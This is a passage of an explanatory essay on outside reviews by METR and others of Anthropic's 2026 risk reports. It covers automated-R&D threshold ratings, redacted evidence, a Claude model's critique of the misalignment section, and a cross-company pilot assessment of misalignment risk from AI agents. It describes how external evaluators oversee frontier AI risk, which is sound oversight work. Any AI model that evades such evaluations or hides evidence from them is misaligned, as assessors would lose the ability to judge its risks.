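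METR said that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Uncertainty therefore justified a higher rating until better evidence lowered it. Anthropic planned to correct the public report, and METR wrote a second review to match the corrections, but METR recommends its original review because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

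In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. They call the review "relatively lightweight" and had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators. They made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change any conclusions. Because they worked only from Anthropic's text, they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but they had no independent way to find evidence the company had overlooked. This limitation matters because the February report had left out the contractor platforms.

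In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more information, because Anthropic provided the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15, the report's cutoff date, was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for research automation.

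These two findings are consistent. An early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high, so a company can have close to even odds of having crossed such a threshold while the chance of catastrophe is still small. The disagreement with Anthropic is about how to treat a doubling that is only plausible, which is not enough under the July wording.

METR's broader judgement allowed about equally for faster and slower progress. According to Brinsa, most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Both figures are about a factor of 1.5 from the central estimate. Cotra went further than her colleagues' review. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she said that from reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the models had already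 crossed the threshold. The two views don't necessarily conflict, because she was writing about the situation in November and the review was about July.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November review and from the longer study behind it, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

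That reason is legitimate, but it affects the two tails unequally. A developer has more reason to hide a method that greatly speeds up research than a failed attempt, which is usually less valuable to competitors. The public evidence may therefore make fast progress look less well supported than it is. Readers who discount whatever they can't check will then give too little weight to the downside tail, even if METR's own conclusion is balanced.

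The redacted evidence may make a stronger case than the public evidence does, as Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. METR also never tested the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

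Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic's redactions also affected the misalignment section of the August report. The company had asked Mythos 5 to check the draft against internal documents, which took the model 24 minutes. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, as its review noted, but the criticisms were specific enough for people with access to check. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Another was that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when it could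 have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, according to The Next Web, but left the incident out.

Other companies' ratings are hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds classify what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's ratings describe the harm that remains after safeguards. A closer comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the same four weeks at all four companies, and METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions. An outside assessor that applies one scale to several developers can at least ensure that "low" means the same thing for each of them.
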